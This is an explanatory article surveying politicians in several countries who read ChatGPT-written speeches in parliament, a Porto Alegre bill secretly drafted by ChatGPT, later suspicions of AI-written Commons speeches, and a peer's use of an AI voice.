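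## Who else has read out AI-written speeches in a parliament?

At least seven politicians outside Australia read out text by ChatGPT in a parliament between December 2022 and the start of June 2023. Like Hill, most of them read a passage as though it were their own, then told the chamber that a chatbot had written it and used the surprise to make a point, usually about AI. Several also said they were the first to do this in their parliament. The tactic only works while nobody expects it, which may be why these speeches came so close together.

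| Date | Speaker | Text by ChatGPT | When the speaker revealed it | Point the speaker made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 December 2022 | Luke Evans, UK House of Commons | 324 words and a poem, about 40 per cent of the speech | After reading, when another member asked | Britain needs an AI regulator |
| 20 December 2022 | Kevin Brennan, UK House of Commons | About 440 words, and its description of itself | After reading | Musicians should control AI's use of their work |
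| 25 January 2023 | Jake Auchincloss, US House of Representatives | About 130 words, the whole speech | To the press, the same day | Congress should act early on AI |
| 6 February 2023 | Julian Hill, Australian House of Representatives | 460 words, about 15 per cent | After each passage | Governments should start work on AGI |
| February 2023 | Sharren Haskel, Israeli Knesset | The main text | After reading | Judicial reform is dividing Israel |
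| 29 March 2023 | Kazuma Nakatani, Japanese House of Representatives | Questions and a model answer | During the session | The chatbot answers better than the prime minister |
| 31 May 2023 | Mette Frederiksen, Danish Folketing | About 145 words, the opening of a speech of over 20 minutes | After reading | Denmark is behind on regulating AI |
| Reported 1 June 2023 | Marco Lombardo, Italian Senate | The whole speech on a bill | After reading | Italy needs a serious debate on AI |

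### Britain, seven weeks before Hill

Luke Evans, a Conservative and former family doctor, chose the British Parliament's debate before the Christmas break, when members may raise almost any subject. He had asked ChatGPT for a Churchillian speech on the state of the United Kingdom over the previous 12 months. Hansard's *Christmas Adjournment* (2022) shows that he hinted at this at the start, saying that it might be a first and that he was going to quote. His office put ChatGPT's text at 324 words, which matches Hansard.

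The text is a poor account of 2022. It praises the furlough scheme, which paid the wages of workers idled by the pandemic and had closed in September 2021, and it treats Britain's departure from the European Union in January 2020 as recent news. It leaves out the war in Ukraine, the Queen's death and the year's three prime ministers. The likely cause is that the model's training data stopped too early, which was also the cause of Hill's empty summary of the news. The text also credits Churchill with a line about success and failure that he is not known to have said, and Evans did not point out any of these problems.

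As soon as Evans finished reading, the Labour member Kevin Brennan asked whether Evans or an AI had written the text. Evans said ChatGPT had, then spoke in his own words about school essays, driverless cars and legal liability. He wanted a regulator for algorithms and AI that would work alongside the technology as it developed, as he said the medicines regulator had done with vaccines. He then read a rhyming poem by ChatGPT about Parliament at Christmas. Including the poem, he read out about 455 words by ChatGPT, almost exactly as many as Hill, in a speech less than half as long.

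Arnold, in *Tory MP reads out AI-generated speech in Commons 'first'*, reported that Brennan had also used AI for a large part of his own speech. Brennan joked that his words came from "Kevin intelligence", but in Hansard the joke covers only his question to Evans. He then read a long passage about AI and the music industry, with five comparisons that begin "It's like", and afterwards told the House that ChatGPT had written it. Hansard keeps the American spellings "analyze" and "unauthorized" in that passage, while Brennan's own part has "authorisation".

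Brennan also read out ChatGPT's description of itself, including the statement that it could not browse the internet or get new information. This limitation explained why Evans's review of the year, from the same afternoon, was out of date. Brennan argued in his own words that songwriters should be able to license their music to AI companies and be paid for it.

The government answered Evans more warmly than anyone answered Hill in the Australian House. Penny Mordaunt, who closed the debate for the government, called his speech a parliamentary first and agreed that politicians had to move faster. Like Hill, Evans kept raising the issue. In June 2023 he asked a Foreign Office minister what Britain was doing about a global framework for AI (Office of Luke Evans, 2023), and she pointed to the safety summit that Britain was about to host.

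### Washington: a reveal outside the chamber

Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat, read the US House of Representatives a one-minute speech written by ChatGPT. It announced a bill for a joint American and Israeli centre for AI research. He did not tell the House that a chatbot had written the speech, and the official text, Congressional Record's *Cementing the United States-Israel AI Partnership* (2023), does not mention ChatGPT.

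Jake Auchincloss told reporters the same day that ChatGPT had written his speech. His office's *ChatGPT goes to Washington* (2023), which reproduces an Associated Press story, quotes him as betting that none of the dozen or so colleagues on the floor had known. He asked ChatGPT for 100 words to deliver in the House and refined the prompt several times. According to *Congressman Reads ChatGPT-Generated Speech in House of Representatives* (2023), he also gave the program the bill and a press release about it. His only edit was to cut a claim that he was introducing the bill that day.

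The speech only promotes the bill. Auchincloss said afterwards that he did not want Congress to repeat its experience with social media, which had grown faster than lawmakers could react. He also wanted public computing power and data for universities and small developers, as a counterweight to the large technology companies.

News reports often mention Ted Lieu alongside his colleague Auchincloss, but Lieu did not give a speech. He told ChatGPT that it was Congressman Ted Lieu and asked it to write a resolution supporting attention to AI in Congress. The resolution was 168 words long, according to Roll Call's *Lieu, Auchincloss boldly go where AI so far has not* (2023). Lieu's colleagues knew from the beginning that ChatGPT had written it, because he said so when he introduced the measure on 26 January, in his office's *Rep Lieu Introduces First Federal Legislation Ever Written by Artificial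 Intelligence* (2023).

### Jerusalem and Tokyo: the chatbot as a political ally

Israel's president, Isaac Herzog, also used ChatGPT for a speech that winter, though not in parliament. The Jewish Chronicle's *Israel's president becomes first world leader to deliver speech written by ChatGPT* (2023) describes a video he recorded for a cybersecurity conference in Tel Aviv. The chatbot wrote the opening and an inspirational quotation at the end.

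Sharren Haskel, an opposition member of Israel's Knesset, gave a ChatGPT-written speech there later in the month, according to All Israel News. She had asked ChatGPT for a speech on the danger of division in the nation, its causes and its remedies. The government was then pushing through a contested reform of the courts. The Jerusalem Post's *First Knesset speech written by ChatGPT held by MK Haskel* reports that she read out the answer and remarked that AI probably had more intelligence than many elected officials in the building. She then said the AI had understood what the government still did not.

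That was a stretch, because her prompt assumed that division was dangerous and ChatGPT wrote what she had asked for. A government member could have asked for a speech on the danger of judges with too much power and probably got one just as fluent.

Kazuma Nakatani, of Japan's opposition Constitutional Democratic Party, used ChatGPT more playfully to question Prime Minister Fumio Kishida. Time reported that Nakatani told the session he had asked ChatGPT what it would ask the prime minister if it were a member of the lower house. One resulting question was whether Kishida had listened enough to local governments and health workers about a bill on Covid policy. Nakatani also read out an answer by ChatGPT and called it more sincere and focused than Kishida's, according to Asia News Network's *ChatGPT raises host of issues over extent of usage*. South China Morning Post's *ChatGPT competes with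 Japanese prime minister for best responses* (2023) reports that Kishida light-heartedly insisted his own was better.

Nakatani was comparing the chatbot's answer with one that Kishida had help writing too. Japanese members submit their questions in advance, and Kishida replied from a text he had prepared with officials.

### Copenhagen and Rome

Danish prime minister Mette Frederiksen was the only head of government in the group. She opened the debate that closes Denmark's parliamentary year with a few sentences on how hard her coalition had worked, and later revealed that AI had written part of her speech. RTÉ's *Danish Prime Minister delivers speech partly written by AI* puts this disclosure part-way into the speech, but in the official record, Folketinget's *69. møde* (2023), it comes right after the opening sentences. She did not give her prompt. She admitted that the AI's text was slightly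 off on the details of her government's programme, and found it both fascinating and frightening that a machine could write it in seconds.

Frederiksen then addressed most of the speech to young Danes and returned to AI a few minutes later. She said it might help cure serious diseases, but that people would use it for disinformation, hate speech and manipulation of public debate. She was angriest about chatbots that pose as children's friends, one of which had reportedly given advice on self-harm. She said in Danish, "We are behind", and promised regulation.

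Marco Lombardo, a centrist Italian senator, delegated the most to AI. ChatGPT, running on OpenAI's newer model GPT-4, wrote all of his remarks on a treaty about people who live in Italy and work in Switzerland. Maccioni (2023), in *Italian senator reads AI-generated speech in parliament 'to stir debate'*, reported that his staff spent a couple of hours entering information, and ChatGPT then produced the text immediately. Italpress printed the text in full, along with Lombardo's statement that an engineering company had helped to check it.

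Lombardo's speech included specific figures for a tax allowance rising from 7,500 to 10,000 euros, about 89 million euros for border towns, and a development fund growing to more than 220 million euros by 2045. It also criticised the government for leaving the rules on working from home unsettled. Hill, Evans and Frederiksen read out generalities, and Hill and Evans had used prompts of a sentence or two. The information Lombardo's staff supplied probably explains the difference at least as much as the newer model does. His party leader, Carlo Calenda, called the speech "impeccable" but could not say whether it was progress or a step back.

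Hill's warnings were the gravest of the group. Evans was concerned about liability and fairness, Brennan about copyright, Frederiksen about children and public debate, and Lombardo about errors, manipulation and the health of democracy. Their concerns were much closer to the part of Hill's speech that ChatGPT wrote than to the part he took from Naudé and Barten.

### Porto Alegre: a law whose author stayed hidden

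Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, used ChatGPT to write a bill to stop the city charging residents to replace stolen water meters. His prompt was 289 characters long, according to Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024). He told the Associated Press that he put the bill before his 35 colleagues without changing it or telling them where it came from. The council passed it unanimously in October 2023. The law took effect on 23 November, and Rosário revealed six days later that ChatGPT had written it, according to Business Insider.

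Hill's listeners learned a minute late that ChatGPT had written part of his speech, but this mattered little because no vote depended on it. Porto Alegre's councillors learned that a chatbot had written their bill only after the law was in force. They had read the bill, and the merits of a clause about water meters don't depend on who drafted it, but a councillor who knew about the chatbot might have checked the legal wording more carefully.

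Rosário said that the council would not even have voted on the bill if he had revealed its origin. That is a guess, and he had a motive for it, since it justified his secrecy. The other episodes don't test this claim. Most of the verdicts on these texts came from people with a stake in them, such as Calenda judging his own senator and Nakatani judging his opponent. They also already knew which text the chatbot had written. A fair test would show the same text to two groups and tell only one of them that AI had written it.

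### When nobody announces it

Brennan warned in December 2022 that another member might already have used AI for a speech and "not fessed up to the House". By 2025 members of the Commons were accusing each other of it. The Independent's *Labour MPs accused of using ChatGPT to write speeches* reported that the Conservative Tom Tugendhat complained that all he was hearing from the other side was press releases by ChatGPT. His evidence was the phrase "I rise to speak", which he called an Americanism. Windows Central's *British politicians are apparently using ChatGPT to write their speeches* quotes him as saying that "this place has become absurd".

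The Labour MP Mike Reader told PoliticsHome that many colleagues used tools like ChatGPT every day to draft letters and speeches. He and his staff play "ChatGPT Bingo", listening for the same phrase. PoliticsHome searched the debates of both Houses and found the phrase 601 times in 2025 up to the time of its report, compared with 131 in the first eight months of 2024 and 227 in the same months of 2023.

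The comparison with 2024 exaggerates the rise because the general election that summer closed Parliament for more than six weeks, so there were fewer speeches. The phrase still became about 2.6 times as common as it was in 2023. But even if ChatGPT accounts for the whole increase since 2023, 227 of the 601 uses, or 38 per cent, would have occurred without it, and anyone who took the phrase as proof of AI would be wrong more than a third of the time. The election also brought in hundreds of new members, who may have learned the opening from one another.

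Searching for the phrase also misses some AI-written speeches, since it appears in none of the texts that Evans, Brennan and Auchincloss admitted using AI to write. They used an early version of ChatGPT, and later versions may well produce different wording, which is another reason not to rely on one phrase.

A broader analysis by the Pimlico Journal, which Tugendhat cited, followed words in Commons speeches from 2007 to 2025. TechRound's *ChatGPT takes over the Commons* reports steep rises since 2022 in "underscores", "streamline" and "navigating". Eighteen years of data are much better than three, because they show how fast such words came and went before chatbots existed. A rising count still does not give the share of speeches that AI wrote. For that, a researcher needs to know how often a word turns up in speeches that people certainly wrote and in speeches that AI certainly wrote:

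share written by AI = (rate now − human rate) ÷ (AI rate − human rate)

As a made-up example, if a word appears in 1 per cent of human speeches, 11 per cent of AI speeches and 3 per cent of speeches today, then AI wrote about 20 per cent of today's speeches. This estimate depends on accurate rates for human and AI speeches. It will be too high if members have picked up the word from their reading, which raises the human rate, and too low if they edit out words that chatbots overuse. An estimate for the whole House also cannot show whether a particular member wrote a particular speech.

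The UK Parliament's own systems cannot show which speeches were written with AI. In a written answer to the House of Commons (2025), Nick Smith, who spoke for the commission that runs the House, said every parliamentary account holder had access to Microsoft's Copilot Chat, a chatbot that can draft text. He added that Parliament kept no records of how people used it.

The older rules of debate don't fit these speeches well. Brennan joked that the clerks must be wondering whether he had broken the rule against long quotations, much as Hill joked about standing orders. But that rule applies only when a member admits to quoting. The clerks have no grounds to object if a member reads a chatbot's draft as his own, as members have long done with drafts by their staff. Asia News Network reported a debate in Japan about whether officials should use ChatGPT to prepare ministers' replies. The trade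 minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, proposed using it actively in April 2023, then said ten days later that people had to come up with the final answers.

### An AI voice for a member's own words

In October 2026 Baroness Campbell used an AI voice in the House of Lords to deliver a speech she had written, the reverse of Hill's arrangement. She has used a ventilator full-time since 2012. Before that she had spoken for herself, but afterwards she read part of each speech and a personal assistant read the rest. This exhausted her, and some colleagues could not follow her.

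Disability News Service's *Disabled peer uses AI tech to recreate the voice* (2026) reports that Campbell gave the company ElevenLabs old recordings of herself, including an appearance on the radio programme *Desert Island Discs*. Its software copied the tone, rhythm and pitch of her earlier voice and turned her written speech into audio, which a device played in the chamber. Her speech was about a health bill and the budgets that let disabled people arrange their own care, not about AI.

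The Lords procedure committee allowed Campbell to record speeches in advance with the software, as a reasonable adjustment under the Equality Act, Britain's anti-discrimination law. She said the best thing about it was that nobody else would speak for her. Because she has to prepare everything beforehand, she could not use it to answer an unexpected question like the one Brennan put to Evans.
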